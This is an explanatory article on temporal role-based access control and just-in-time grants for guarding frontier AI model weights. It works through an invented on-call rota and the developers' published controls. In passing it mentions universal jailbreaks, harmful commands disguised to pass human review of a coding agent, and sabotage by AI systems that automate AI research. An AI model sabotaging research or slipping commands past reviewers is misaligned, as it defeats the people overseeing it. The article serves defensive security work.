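# Temporal role-based access control and just-in-time access to AI model weights

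## Roles, sessions and time limits on access to model weights

Access control determines who may do what to which data in a computer system. In role-based access control (RBAC), an organisation attaches permissions to roles, such as ward nurse or database administrator, and then assigns people to those roles. Temporal role-based access control adds time constraints. Its two main models, TRBAC (2001) and GTRBAC (2005), give administrators a formal language for specifying when a role is available, for how long and under what conditions. Just-in-time access has a similar aim but is much simpler. Nobody holds the privilege in advance; an engineer requests it when a task comes up, and it expires soon afterwards.

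Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, could use either temporal role-based access control or just-in-time access to protect their model weights. What the formal access control models add to a permission that simply expires depends on who needs access to the weights and when.

### Weights, checkpoints and who reads them

Model weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and they hold most of what the developer paid for in training it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Weights are also convenient to guard, because a company can put them on a few secured servers and control who reaches them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts them with research know-how,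 which spreads through code, documents, conversations and memory.

According to RAND, someone who copies a model's weights needs only two more things to run it: computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The thief can then avoid the developer's usage filters, monitoring and account bans, and nothing done to the original afterwards affects the copy. A developer that discovers the theft can mostly just find out how it happened, whereas a bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

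A training run, the weeks or months of continuous computation that produce the weights, leaves many copies to guard. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, which holds the current weights and the optimizer state, the running statistics the training algorithm uses to compute its next adjustment to the weights. *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a toolkit for such runs, gives two reasons to load a checkpoint: to recover from a failure, and to reuse the model for evaluation or inference (running it to get answers). The system in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) typically saves one every five minutes. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes saving 360 checkpoints from one run of a 65-billion-parameter model. A checkpoint from late in a run differs little from the finished model, and a thief who only wants to run it can discard the optimizer state.

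The training job itself reads checkpoints most often. Its processors work in lockstep, so one failure can stop them all, and the job then reloads its latest checkpoint. *MoFa* (2025) cites Meta's run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 processors, about one every three hours. Because the job loads the checkpoint itself, an engineer who restarts it needs permission to launch the job but not to open the checkpoint file.

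How often a person has to step in after a fault varies considerably. *MoFa* describes systems that detect a fault, isolate it and begin recovery automatically. In the data centre studied in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), developers usually restarted jobs by hand and often had to take turns on call. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) covers runs of 36 and 49 days in which someone had to queue a new job after every error.

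Some work does require access to the weights themselves. *BootSeer* (2025) describes engineers debugging a training run by restarting it several times from a checkpoint saved while the loss (the error that training reduces) was still falling. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions 2 a.m. debugging sessions among the things that published reports leave out. Evaluators also read checkpoints. During the short run in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil-language model, a program copied the newest checkpoint to a separate machine about every two hours, and the team tested some of the copies there while training continued. Researchers may also want intermediate checkpoints to study how learning develops or to try alternatives, as *DataStates-LLM* (2024) notes. Even so, RAND judged that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights and could be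 served by interfaces that resist copying. That leaves a small group of people who need to read the raw file, at hours that nobody can predict exactly.

### An example run

In an invented example, a company trains a frontier model for 56 days, from Monday 1 March to Sunday 25 April 2027. Four engineers, Ada, Ben, Chen and Dita, share on-call duty, which means that one of them must respond to faults at any hour. Shifts run from 08:00 to 20:00 and from 20:00 to 08:00 UTC. Ada (days) and Ben (nights) work the first week, Chen (days) and Dita (nights) work the second, and the pairs keep alternating weekly until the run ends. Each engineer is on call for 28 shifts, or 336 of the run's 1,344 hours. A night shift belongs to the day on which it begins, so Dita's last one starts on Sunday 25 April and ends at 08:00 the next morning.

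The company defines three roles. CheckpointReader lets its holder read checkpoint files from storage. IncidentDebugger lets its holder open a debugging session on the training machines, stop the job and restart it from an earlier checkpoint. This role is nearly as sensitive as the first because those machines hold the weights in memory. ReleaseApprover lets its holder approve the transfer of a checkpoint out of the training cluster, for instance to an outside evaluator. At first, all four engineers get all three roles, as a small team in a hurry might do.

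### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

RBAC had been in use for years before anyone settled its vocabulary. Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2000) complained that the lack of a standard model left people unsure what the term meant, and Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, set out the definitions that became a US national standard in 2004. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on a protected object, such as reading a checkpoint. A role is a job function, with the authority that goes with it. Two relations connect these to people:

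- user-role assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, the set of pairs recording which users are entitled to which roles;
- permission-role assignment, PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES, the set of pairs recording which permissions belong to which roles.

Both relations are many-to-many. In the example, UA has twelve pairs because each of the four engineers has three roles, and one of those pairs is (Ada, CheckpointReader). If Ada moves to another team, an administrator deletes her three pairs and doesn't have to search the storage system for individual permissions.

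A role assigned to Ada grants no permissions until Ada logs in and activates it. Each session belongs to one user, who activates some or all of the roles assigned to them, and the session has all the permissions attached to the activated roles. So if Ada logs in to sign off a transfer and activates only ReleaseApprover, a command in that session to read a checkpoint fails, although Ada is also assigned CheckpointReader. This limits the damage from accidents and from malicious software that can act only within the open session. It does little against someone who has stolen Ada's login, because the thief can activate the other roles too, unless activation requires further proof.

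Ferraiolo and colleagues restrict "user" to human beings for simplicity. In *TRBAC* (2001), Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari also count autonomous agents as users. The wider definition suits a training run, where the job that reloads checkpoints and the program that copies them for evaluation both need a role to read them.

### Assigned, enabled, active

In plain RBAC, users can activate their assigned roles at any time. Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari allow activation only if the user is entitled to the role and the role is enabled at that moment. In their example, part-time staff who may work only on working days between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. keep their role assignments all week, but the role is enabled only during those hours.

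Whether somebody "has" a role therefore depends on three facts: whether the user is assigned to it, whether it is enabled, and whether the user has activated it. Suppose the company enables CheckpointReader from 08:00 to 20:00 each day. Ben, on the night shift, is assigned to the role and tries to activate it at 21:00 on Monday 1 March, but the request fails because the role is disabled. At 09:00 on Tuesday the role is enabled and Ada is assigned to it, but Ada cannot read anything until activating it at 09:05. To find out who could have read a checkpoint at a given time, an auditor needs both the assignments and the enabling hours, because the list of assigned users includes people who could not have activated the role then. The activation records show who activated the role, but they do not prove that the user opened a file.

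Assignments can have time limits as well. *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2005), the GTRBAC paper, gives the example of a role enabled from t3 to t6 and again from t8 to t11, and a user assigned to it from t4 to t10. The user can activate the role only when it is enabled and the assignment is in force, from t4 to t6 and from t8 to t10. The on-call rota needs such limits if one role must serve both the day and the night shift. That role has to be enabled around the clock, and enabling hours apply to everyone assigned to it, so only limits on the individual assignments can keep Ben out during Ada's shift.

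GTRBAC gives every role one of three states. A disabled role cannot be used in any session. An enabled role is available to the users entitled to it, but none of them is using it. An active role is one that at least one user has activated. The possible moves are these:

| State before | Event | State after |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | The schedule or an administrator enables the role | Enabled |
| Enabled | A first user activates it | Active |
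| Active | Another user activates it, or one of several sessions drops it | Active |
| Active | The last session using it drops it | Enabled |
| Enabled or active | The schedule or an administrator disables it | Disabled |

A role cannot go directly from disabled to active, so an engineer cannot activate a role that the schedule has disabled. Each role has a single state shared by all its users, so CheckpointReader is active whether Ada, Chen or both are using it.

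The last row does not settle what should happen if CheckpointReader goes from active to disabled at 20:00 while Ada is halfway through copying a file. The system could cut off the copy or let it finish. Joshi and colleagues raise the same question about a user in the middle of a transaction, but leave it for future work because they think the answer depends on the application. For weights, the cautious choice is to cut off the copy, though this will sometimes interrupt a repair.

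Joshi and colleagues also criticise TRBAC for not clearly defining enabling and activation as distinct concepts. That is a little harsh, because TRBAC's rule for activation requests already depends on the difference. But TRBAC's schedules can only enable and disable roles, and cannot refer to what users do with a role once it is enabled. The TRBAC paper lists the number of users activating a role among its hoped-for additions. GTRBAC has an explicit active state, so it can limit how long a role stays in use and how many people use it at once.

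### Standing access, just-in-time access and time-bound grants

Standing access is a privilege that someone holds continuously, whether or not they are using it. All four engineers would have it if the company assigned them CheckpointReader on 1 March and left the role enabled throughout the run. Ben could then read the weights in any of the run's 1,344 hours, including the three quarters that fall outside Ben's shifts.

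Just-in-time access is a privilege granted when someone needs it and removed soon afterwards. The usual instrument is a time-bound grant: a single approved permission with an expiry time and no link to any wider schedule. The formal counterpart is older than either temporal role model. Bertino, Bettini and colleagues (1996), in *A Temporal Access Control Mechanism for Database Systems*, defined a temporal authorization as a time interval paired with a user, an object, a type of access, a plus or minus sign for permission or denial, and the person who granted it. If a loss spike wakes Ben at 02:10 on Wednesday 3 March and Chen approves four hours of access, the record reads:

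([3 March 02:10, 3 March 06:10], (Ben, checkpoint, read, +, Chen))

The system automatically revokes the authorization at 06:10. In the same notation, standing access is an authorization whose interval runs from the moment it is granted to infinity.

Just-in-time access ties each grant to a need, which an expiry time alone does not do. A manager could issue Ben a grant in February that covers the whole run and ends on 25 April, but for eight weeks it would work exactly like standing access. If Ben instead received four hours of access for each of five incidents that required reading the weights, the exposure would fall from 1,344 hours to 20. Limiting access to Ben's on-call shifts would reduce it only to 336 hours.

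How much protection those 20 hours give depends on how quickly someone can copy the weights out. The *Agaram 2.5B* copier took 30 to 70 minutes to move about 33 GB off the training machine. RAND expects frontier weights to fill terabytes, and at that speed one terabyte would take 15 to 35 hours, far longer than any of Ben's grants. Transfers inside a data centre can be much faster. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* reports writing checkpoints to storage at over 10 GiB per second from each machine, and at that speed a terabyte takes about a minute and a half. A four-hour limit therefore reduces the hours in which a stolen login is useful, but it stops a theft under way only if the network out of the cluster is slow or the company throttles it.

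### Where the models came from

The temporal role models grew out of work on databases. In 1996 Bertino and colleagues observed that a typical commercial database could not limit a user's access to a table to a day or a week, and their time intervals filled that gap. Two years later Bertino, Bettini and colleagues, in *An Access Control Model Supporting Periodicity Constraints and Temporal Reasoning* (1998), added authorizations that recur, such as 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. on working days. TRBAC borrowed their notation for recurring time and applied it to roles instead of individual permissions. The dblp bibliography page *RBAC 2000* lists the first version among the papers of a workshop in Berlin in July 2000, and the journal article followed in August 2001. GTRBAC, published in January 2005, extended the time limits to role assignments and activations. Elisa Bertino is an author of all four models.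 They came before the just-in-time products that companies use today but are not necessarily their ancestors, because those products had other precedents. For example, tickets in Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, typically expired after 8 to 24 hours, although the 1998 paper points out that they proved only who a user was and did not grant access to any particular file.

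## Granting temporary access one request at a time

Before adopting a formal schedule, the company could simply give nobody standing access to the weights and issue a time-bound grant whenever an engineer needs one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they protect their weights in roughly this way. Temporal role models are worth adopting only if they improve on this baseline.

### From request to log entry

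When the loss spike wakes Ben at 02:10 on Wednesday 3 March, he has no access to the checkpoints but is eligible to request it. Getting access takes seven steps.

1. Ben requests a specific permission for a specific time, in this case read access to the run's checkpoints for four hours. A narrower request would name only the last checkpoint before the spike and the first one after it.
2. Ben writes a justification, such as the number of the alarm and the reason the training logs cannot explain it.
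3. Ben authenticates by touching a physical security key, a small device that proves its presence by answering a cryptographic challenge. A thief who has only Ben's password gets no further.
4. The system asks Chen to decide. Chen checks that the alarm is real and that the request fits it, then approves, shortens or refuses the grant. The system must not let Ben approve the request, or this step achieves nothing.
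5. The system issues the grant with a start time, an end time and a temporary credential. The storage system checks the credential when Ben opens a file.
6. At 06:10 the system removes the permission, and nobody has to remember to do it. If the repair is still going on, Ben makes a new request.
7. The system logs the request, the reason, the decision and the times, and the storage system logs which files Ben opened. Refusals belong in the log too. Neither Ben nor Chen should be able to edit it.

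In the 1996 notation, the authorization for this grant runs from 02:10 to 06:10, which assumes that Chen answers immediately. But Chen is not on shift that week and may need 15 minutes to wake up and find a laptop, so the system should count the four hours from when it issues the grant. The company also needs someone to approve requests at any hour of the night. With one engineer on call per shift, the approver is always off duty, so the company ends up with a second rota for approvers.

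Grants can work through roles. The system could add the pair (Ben, CheckpointReader) to the user-role assignment when Chen approves and delete it four hours later. During those four hours, Ben has every permission attached to the role, which is a good reason to give the role few permissions.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (5 June 2024) describes an internal service called AccessManager. Policies determine who may approve each request, and they can be strict or loose depending on the resource. OpenAI requires more than one party to approve access to storage that holds model weights. Grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period, and users lose their privileges unless the grant is renewed.

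People requesting access often don't know what to ask for, and those who can't find the right role tend to end up with a broad one. To help with this, OpenAI connected GPT-4 to AccessManager so that employees can search for a resource and get suggested roles that grant access to it. People check those suggestions before anyone receives access. OpenAI also wrote that exceptions are sometimes vital for research, provided that other controls compensate for them.

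According to its policy update log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic published a plan in October 2024 to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" within the company, which suggests that some employees had standing access at the time. Anthropic planned to replace this access with temporary grants that carried only the permissions needed for the job.

By May 2025 Anthropic had a working system, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards for models that might substantially help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Under what Anthropic calls two-party control, any employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic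 said this gives security staff less to monitor and makes a thief who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights. It had already discussed two-party control in a July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*.

Later statements keep this design and add detail. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 again lists approval by a second employee, and adds that privileged cloud identities, the accounts with far-reaching rights over its cloud systems, must re-authenticate every hour. If Ben's four-hour grant worked this way, somebody who hijacked the session at 02:30 would lose it at about 03:10 without Ben's key. The hourly check confirms that Ben is still there, but unlike expiry, it doesn't lead anyone to ask again whether Ben still needs the files.

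Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists ten controls on weights, including two-party approval and hourly re-authentication, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six, so an outsider cannot tell whether any caveats apply to two-party approval.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written to meet Californian and European rules, gives multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging as examples of its controls on unreleased weights. The examples do not include expiring access, though OpenAI says its list of measures is incomplete. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges"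 after a security incident involving Hugging Face. So some standing privileges still existed two years after the AccessManager post. OpenAI did not say whether they belonged to people or to software, or whether any of them gave access to weights.

These accounts come from the companies themselves, which describe the design of their systems but not how often employees request access, how often approvers refuse, or how long a grant lasts. OpenAI's "specified period" could be four hours or four months. Exceptions also matter, because an engineer with a permanent exemption skips all seven steps. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work it still had to do, but did not say how many there were.

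### Insiders who can ask for access

Two-party control makes a stolen account less useful. Its protection against the engineers themselves is harder to judge, and Anthropic's policy has been unusually explicit about this.

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025. It required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the weights of ASL-3 models. The policy defined basic insider risk as coming from a person without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights, and sophisticated insider risk as coming from a person who had persistent access or could request time-limited access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insider risk, but put sophisticated insider risk and insiders working under the influence of a state out of scope.

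The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on eligibility, not skill. Ada, Ben, Chen and Dita would all be sophisticated insiders from the day the company let them request grants, while an expert hacker in the sales department who could not request them would be a basic insider. Read literally, the definitions also overlap. At noon, with no grant in force, Ben counts as basic because he has neither persistent nor time-limited access, but he also counts as sophisticated because he can request access. Presumably the exclusion takes precedence. Because the definition covers systems that process weights, it would also include anyone who could request the IncidentDebugger role, even if that person never opened a checkpoint file.

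Anthropic explains its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involved many people getting hold of an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a prompting technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and it judged that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. It was also concerned about AI that automates AI research, but there the danger was mostly sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which does not require stolen weights.

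The first part of this argument overlooks that one employee who posts the weights online gives an unguarded model to everyone who downloads them, so even a few possible thieves could lead to many users. Anthropic could make the separate argument that such an employee is improbable.

The exclusion means that Anthropic did not claim to be well protected against the people the grants are for. It doesn't mean that the company has no defences against them. Ben would still need Chen's approval, and Anthropic said in its May 2025 announcement of the safeguards that it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

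Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect from 8 July 2026, no longer sorts insiders into these classes, and the exclusion now appears only in the changelog. Anthropic has stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future levels of AI capability because it found them too rigid. It now sets out what a developer should be able to argue about its risks. For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to such measures unilaterally.

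In its February 2026 report, Anthropic repeats the definition of sophisticated insiders and says that defending against them needs more security investment than the company has achieved. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still leaves these insiders out of scope for existing models and adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard.

### Evaluators from outside

Outside evaluators do not work for the company and may need access for weeks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes rules for these evaluators, based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The researchers work at RUSI, a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. The paper lists time-bound access among the established security principles that should govern evaluations, along with least privilege (giving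 people no more access than their task requires).

Several of their proposals apply that principle. They recommend that developers program credentials to expire automatically. Both sides should write expiry dates into their contracts, check regularly who still has access and look for dormant accounts. Evaluators who try to break a model's safeguards should get a limited time to do so. The report, published in May 2026, found that access decisions "remain ad hoc" and that no shared international standard existed.

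Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. They give access that persists too long a high rating where evaluators can modify the weights or reach the computing infrastructure, but mark it as not applicable where evaluators can only read the weights. They don't explain why. It makes some sense, since a thief who has copied all the weights no longer needs the account. But an evaluator's forgotten account is still a risk before anyone copies them, and having the account expire would remove that risk.

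An evaluator who has copied the checkpoint still has it after their credential expires. For this reason the paper also proposes environments from which evaluators cannot export files, and contracts that require them to destroy data. In the example run, the most important decision is therefore the one the holder of ReleaseApprover makes before the checkpoint leaves the cluster.

### Strengths of the simple grant

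Time-bound grants need very little configuration. The company sets a list of eligible people, a list of approvers and a maximum duration, and commercial access products already handle most of the steps. Nobody has to enter the rota into the system. If Ben and Ada swap shifts on Thursday, Ada makes any request needed that night. If access followed a schedule, an administrator would have to change the schedule from Ben to Ada.

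Mistakes with temporary grants also tend to be safe, because a grant that everyone forgets about still expires. With a recurring schedule, an engineer who has left the team may keep getting access every night if an administrator forgets to update it.

The baseline's main advantage over a rule that opens a role at 20:00 is that a person looks at each request. Chen knows whether there is an alarm tonight and whether reading the weights is a sensible response to it. Chen can also notice that Ben has asked three times this week, or phone to confirm that the request came from Ben.

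Approvers may not review each request carefully. Anthropic's February 2026 report contains some evidence from a similar task, in which employees review commands before its coding agent, Claude Code, runs them. This review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task, probably because employees had stopped being cautious after seeing almost only harmless commands. Requests for weights are much rarer and more serious, so approvers may well pay closer attention to them.

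If each of the four engineers has five incidents that require the weights, approvers decide 20 requests in eight weeks and can think about each one. If the company wanted the on-call engineer to have access at all times through four-hour grants, it would need 336 approvals over the run, or six a day, and most of them would be routine. The approvers would then be enforcing a rota by hand, which a schedule could do automatically.

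### Five tests for a schedule

A formal schedule has to earn its extra complexity. The following tests apply to any arrangement the company might choose, including plain grants.

1. Does access stay within a person's shift? Suppose Ben asks for four hours at 06:30, and Chen approves at once. Ben's shift ends at 08:00, but the grant lasts until 10:30. Chen could have shortened it to 90 minutes, but a plain grant has no link to the rota, so everything depends on Chen remembering to check.

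2. Does anything cap total use across renewals? Each four-hour grant may look reasonable on its own while 84 of them cover all 336 hours of Ben's on-call duty. The total also matters for theft. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave its secure environments, and in May 2025 it called those limits preliminary. To stop somebody taking a terabyte within one four-hour grant, the company would have to hold outgoing traffic below about 69 MB per second. At a tenth of that rate a patient thief still gets the whole terabyte in ten grants, unless someone notices the traffic or a rule counts the hours.

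3. Does access follow a run that slips? If hardware faults push the end of training from 25 April to 28 April, short grants cause no difficulty, because the engineers go on requesting them for as long as there are incidents. A long grant with a fixed date does cause trouble. An outside evaluator whose access ends on 25 April loses it three days before the finished model exists, and somebody has to notice and issue another.

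4. Is there a rule for conflicting instructions? At 03:00 on 3 March a security manager suspects an intrusion and orders that nobody may read checkpoints until morning. Ben has a grant that Chen approved, valid until 06:10. A plain grant contains nothing to settle which instruction prevails. The company can decide that a denial always wins, but it has to decide this beforehand and build it into the system, since two people arguing by telephone at 03:00 may settle it badly.

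5. Can one compute in advance who could read the weights at 03:00 next Tuesday? On 3 March, next Tuesday is 9 March. Under standing access the answer is all four engineers. Under just-in-time access nobody has a grant for that hour yet, and the most an auditor can compute is who might get one. If the engineers may approve one another's requests, that is again all four, and any two of them acting together would be enough. According to the rota, only Dita should be able to read them.

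## Writing a training run and an on-call rota as a schedule

A computer can enforce the on-call rota only if it is written unambiguously. TRBAC and GTRBAC share a notation for this, which Bertino and colleagues based on a 1992 proposal by Niezette and Stevenne.

### Calendars and periodic expressions

In this notation, a calendar such as Hours, Days or Months is an endless series of numbered intervals with no gaps between them. One calendar is a subcalendar of another if each interval of the second consists of whole intervals of the first. Hours is a subcalendar of Days, written Hours ⊑ Days. Weeks is not a subcalendar of Months, because most months begin or end in the middle of a week.

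A periodic expression combines calendars into a recurring set of intervals:

P = O₁·C₁ + O₂·C₂ + … + Oₙ·Cₙ ▷ r·C_d

The part before the ▷ sign sets when each interval starts, and the part after it sets how long the interval lasts. The calendars C₁ to Cₙ run from coarse to fine, each a subcalendar of the one before. Each O selects intervals of its calendar, by number or with the word "all", and O₁ is always "all". The duration is r intervals of the calendar C_d, which must be a subcalendar of Cₙ. Bertino and colleagues give the example all·Years + {3, 7}·Months ▷ 2·Months, which means the two-month intervals starting each March and each July.

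The day shift, from 08:00 to 20:00, is

all·Days + 9·Hours ▷ 12·Hours

The expression all·Days + 9·Hours ▷ 12·Hours means a twelve-hour period starting in the ninth hour of every day. Hour 1 begins at midnight, a convention stated in *Mining Hierarchical Temporal Roles with Multiple Metrics* (Stoller and Bui, 2018), so hour 9 begins at 08:00. An administrator who writes 8·Hours because the shift starts at eight o'clock moves it to 07:00–19:00. The night shift is all·Days + 21·Hours ▷ 12·Hours. It needs no special treatment to run past midnight, because the duration counts twelve hours from the start.

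A periodic expression P repeats forever, so the models pair it with bounds, [begin, end]. The function Sol([begin, end], P) gives the set of instants t that lie inside an interval generated by P and satisfy begin ≤ t ≤ end. Both papers use Hours as the finest calendar, so an instant is a whole hour, and 03:00 means the hour that starts at 03:00.

### The rota in four expressions

The pairs of engineers alternate weekly, so the rota repeats every two weeks and needs a two-week calendar. TRBAC lets administrators generate new calendars from existing ones. Stoller and Bui used a four-week calendar, Quadweeks, for hospital staff whose weekend duty rotates. For the training run, let Fortnights be the calendar of 14-day intervals, one of which begins at midnight on Monday 1 March 2027. The rota then takes four lines to write.

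| Engineer | Periodic expression |
|---|---|
| Ada | all·Fortnights + {1,…,7}·Days + 9·Hours ▷ 12·Hours |
| Ben | all·Fortnights + {1,…,7}·Days + 21·Hours ▷ 12·Hours |
| Chen | all·Fortnights + {8,…,14}·Days + 9·Hours ▷ 12·Hours |
| Dita | all·Fortnights + {8,…,14}·Days + 21·Hours ▷ 12·Hours |

The correct bounds are [3/1/2027:09, 4/26/2027:08], from the ninth hour of 1 March to the eighth hour of 26 April, with dates in the American order that the papers use. Using only the first and last dates of the run, [3/1/2027, 4/25/2027], would cut off Dita's last shift at midnight, although it ends at 08:00 on 26 April. It would also give Dita access from midnight to 08:00 on 1 March, because the expression generates a shift that starts on 28 February, before the run. Dita would gain eight hours and lose eight, so a check that everyone has 336 hours would miss both errors.

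With the bounds fixed, anyone can work out who may read checkpoints at a given instant.

- 03:00 on Tuesday 9 March lies in the night shift that began at 20:00 on Monday, day 8 of the fortnight. Dita's expression generates that shift, and nobody else's covers the instant.
- 03:00 on Monday 8 March is also on day 8, but the shift containing it began on Sunday, day 7, so the answer is Ben.
- 09:00 on Monday 26 April is on day 1 of a new fortnight, and Ada's expression covers it. The bounds exclude it, so nobody can read the checkpoints.

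If hardware faults stretch the run to 28 April, the schedule's end date locks out the whole team until an administrator or a trigger (a rule that reacts to events) moves it.

### Scheduling the role

TRBAC puts these expressions to work through periodic events. A periodic event has the form (I, P, p:E), where I is the pair of bounds, P is a periodic expression, E is the instruction to enable or disable a role, and p is a priority for settling conflicts. Suppose the company wants transfers out of the cluster approved only in the daytime, when the security team is at work. Leaving out the priorities, it writes two events:

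(I, all·Days + 9·Hours ▷ 12·Hours, enable ReleaseApprover)

(I, all·Days + 21·Hours ▷ 12·Hours, disable ReleaseApprover)

The second event is necessary because, in TRBAC, a role keeps its state until some event changes it. With only the first, the role would be enabled at 08:00 on 1 March and never disabled. For the same reason, an event's effect can outlast its bounds, which limit only when the event happens. If the company only enabled CheckpointReader in every hour of the run, the role would stay enabled after 26 April. The company would also need an event that disables the role from that morning on, with ∞ as its end date.

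Joshi and colleagues say that GTRBAC's version of these entries sets the exact intervals in which a role is enabled, and their hospital example has no matching entries to disable the doctors' roles. An administrator who copied that style into a system built on TRBAC's rules would leave every role enabled after its interval ended.

Enabling hours are the same for everyone who holds a role, so they suit ReleaseApprover but not CheckpointReader, which somebody needs at every hour. The company could give each engineer a separate role with its own hours, or it could use TRBAC's individual exceptions. Bertino and colleagues introduce these with the example of Mary, a trainee nurse who does something dangerous. The administrator disables the trainee role for her alone and can restore it later. Exceptions can also recur on a schedule, so the company could keep CheckpointReader enabled and disable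 it for each engineer outside their shifts.

This works, but a forgotten exception grants access when it should deny it. Anyone with the role can read the weights at any hour unless an exception blocks them, so a fifth engineer who joins in April would have round-the-clock access if the administrator forgot to add the exceptions.

### Scheduling the people and the permissions

GTRBAC applies the same notation to the two relations that connect people with permissions. The event in a periodicity constraint can be "assignU r to u", which assigns user u to role r, or "assignP p to r", which attaches permission p to role r. Each has a counterpart that removes the link. Ada's line in the rota becomes

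(I, P_Ada, assignU CheckpointReader to Ada)

where P_Ada is Ada's expression from the table. A newcomer without such an entry has no access, which is the safer failure.

A timed assignment still has no effect while the role is disabled. If permissions are timed too, a user can exercise a permission only while the role is enabled, the user's assignment is in force and the role holds the permission.

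This overlap rule can easily go wrong at night. *Generalized Temporal Role Based Access Control Model (GTRBAC) Part II* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2003), a companion report, describes a hospital schedule in which a doctor, Alice, has the NightDoctor role on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and a colleague has it on the other days. The role is enabled at night, which the GTRBAC paper defines as 21:00 to 09:00. On a literal reading, Alice starts work at 21:00 on Monday and loses the role at midnight, when the colleague's assignment begins. The training company avoids this by including the hours of the shift, not just the days, in each assignment.

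The company can therefore put the time limit on the role, on a person's assignment to the role, or on a permission. Limiting the role needs the fewest entries when everyone keeps the same hours. Limiting the assignment suits hours that vary by person, as in a rota. Limiting the permission suits dates that depend on the data. For example, an Evaluator role could exist throughout the run but gain permission to read the finished weights only on 26 April, with no change to who holds the role.

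### How much of the notation is necessary

These options overlap, and in 2005 Joshi, Bertino and Ghafoor proved in *An Analysis of Expressiveness and Design Issues* that GTRBAC could do without some of them. They call two configurations activity-equivalent if every user can acquire the same permissions at the same times under both. They give procedures for converting a configuration into an activity-equivalent one with no timed assignments or timed permissions. To replace Ada's timed assignment, for instance, the procedure creates a new role for her, enables it during her shifts, assigns her to it permanently and links it to CheckpointReader. Time limits on roles, together with GTRBAC's triggers and its limits on how long and how often a role is in use, are enough to reproduce every pattern of access.

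The price is a larger configuration. The paper compares three ways to schedule five doctors who share a DayDoctor role but work different days of the week:

| Method | New roles | Timed entries | Permanent assignments | Links to DayDoctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time each doctor's assignment | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| One timed role per doctor | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One timed role per non-overlapping period | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

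The last method groups together all the days on which the same doctors work. Here there are four groups: Sunday and Tuesday; Thursday and Friday; Monday and Wednesday; and Saturday. In the worst case, n people need 2ⁿ − 1 groups, so with one role per group, five doctors would need 31 roles.

The on-call rota has four pieces because the shifts never overlap. If the company adds a short handover, during which the outgoing and incoming engineers both have access, there are eight pieces, one for each engineer's time alone and one for each pair that shares a handover (Ada and Ben, Ben and Chen, Chen and Dita, Dita and Ada). That requires eight roles and twelve permanent assignments, compared with four timed assignments.

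Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend timing the assignments in most cases. Their main exception is a large group with the same hours. If 200 doctors all work days, it is better to time the DayDoctor role once and assign everyone to it permanently, because the system can check a permanent assignment faster than a timed one. They also point out that the rewriting changes how the policy reads. "Ada is scheduled for this role in these hours" becomes "this role is available in these hours", and an auditor has to work out why. Their claims about convenience rest on examples and on counts of roles and constraints, not on tests with administrators. For four engineers, the counts are convincing enough to justify timing the assignments to CheckpointReader and IncidentDebugger, and timing the ReleaseApprover role itself.

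### Where schedules go wrong

The clocks change twice during the run, in the United States on 14 March and in the European Union on 28 March. A schedule in UTC stays fixed, so shifts move by an hour in local time. Suppose Dita works in California and Ada in Paris. Dita's shift starts at noon local time before the American change and at 13:00 after it. If Dita keeps working from noon to midnight local time, Dita arrives an hour before access begins on Sunday 14 March and leaves at 07:00 UTC on Monday, but Ada doesn't start until 08:00 UTC. For that hour nobody is on duty, although Dita's account can still read the weights.

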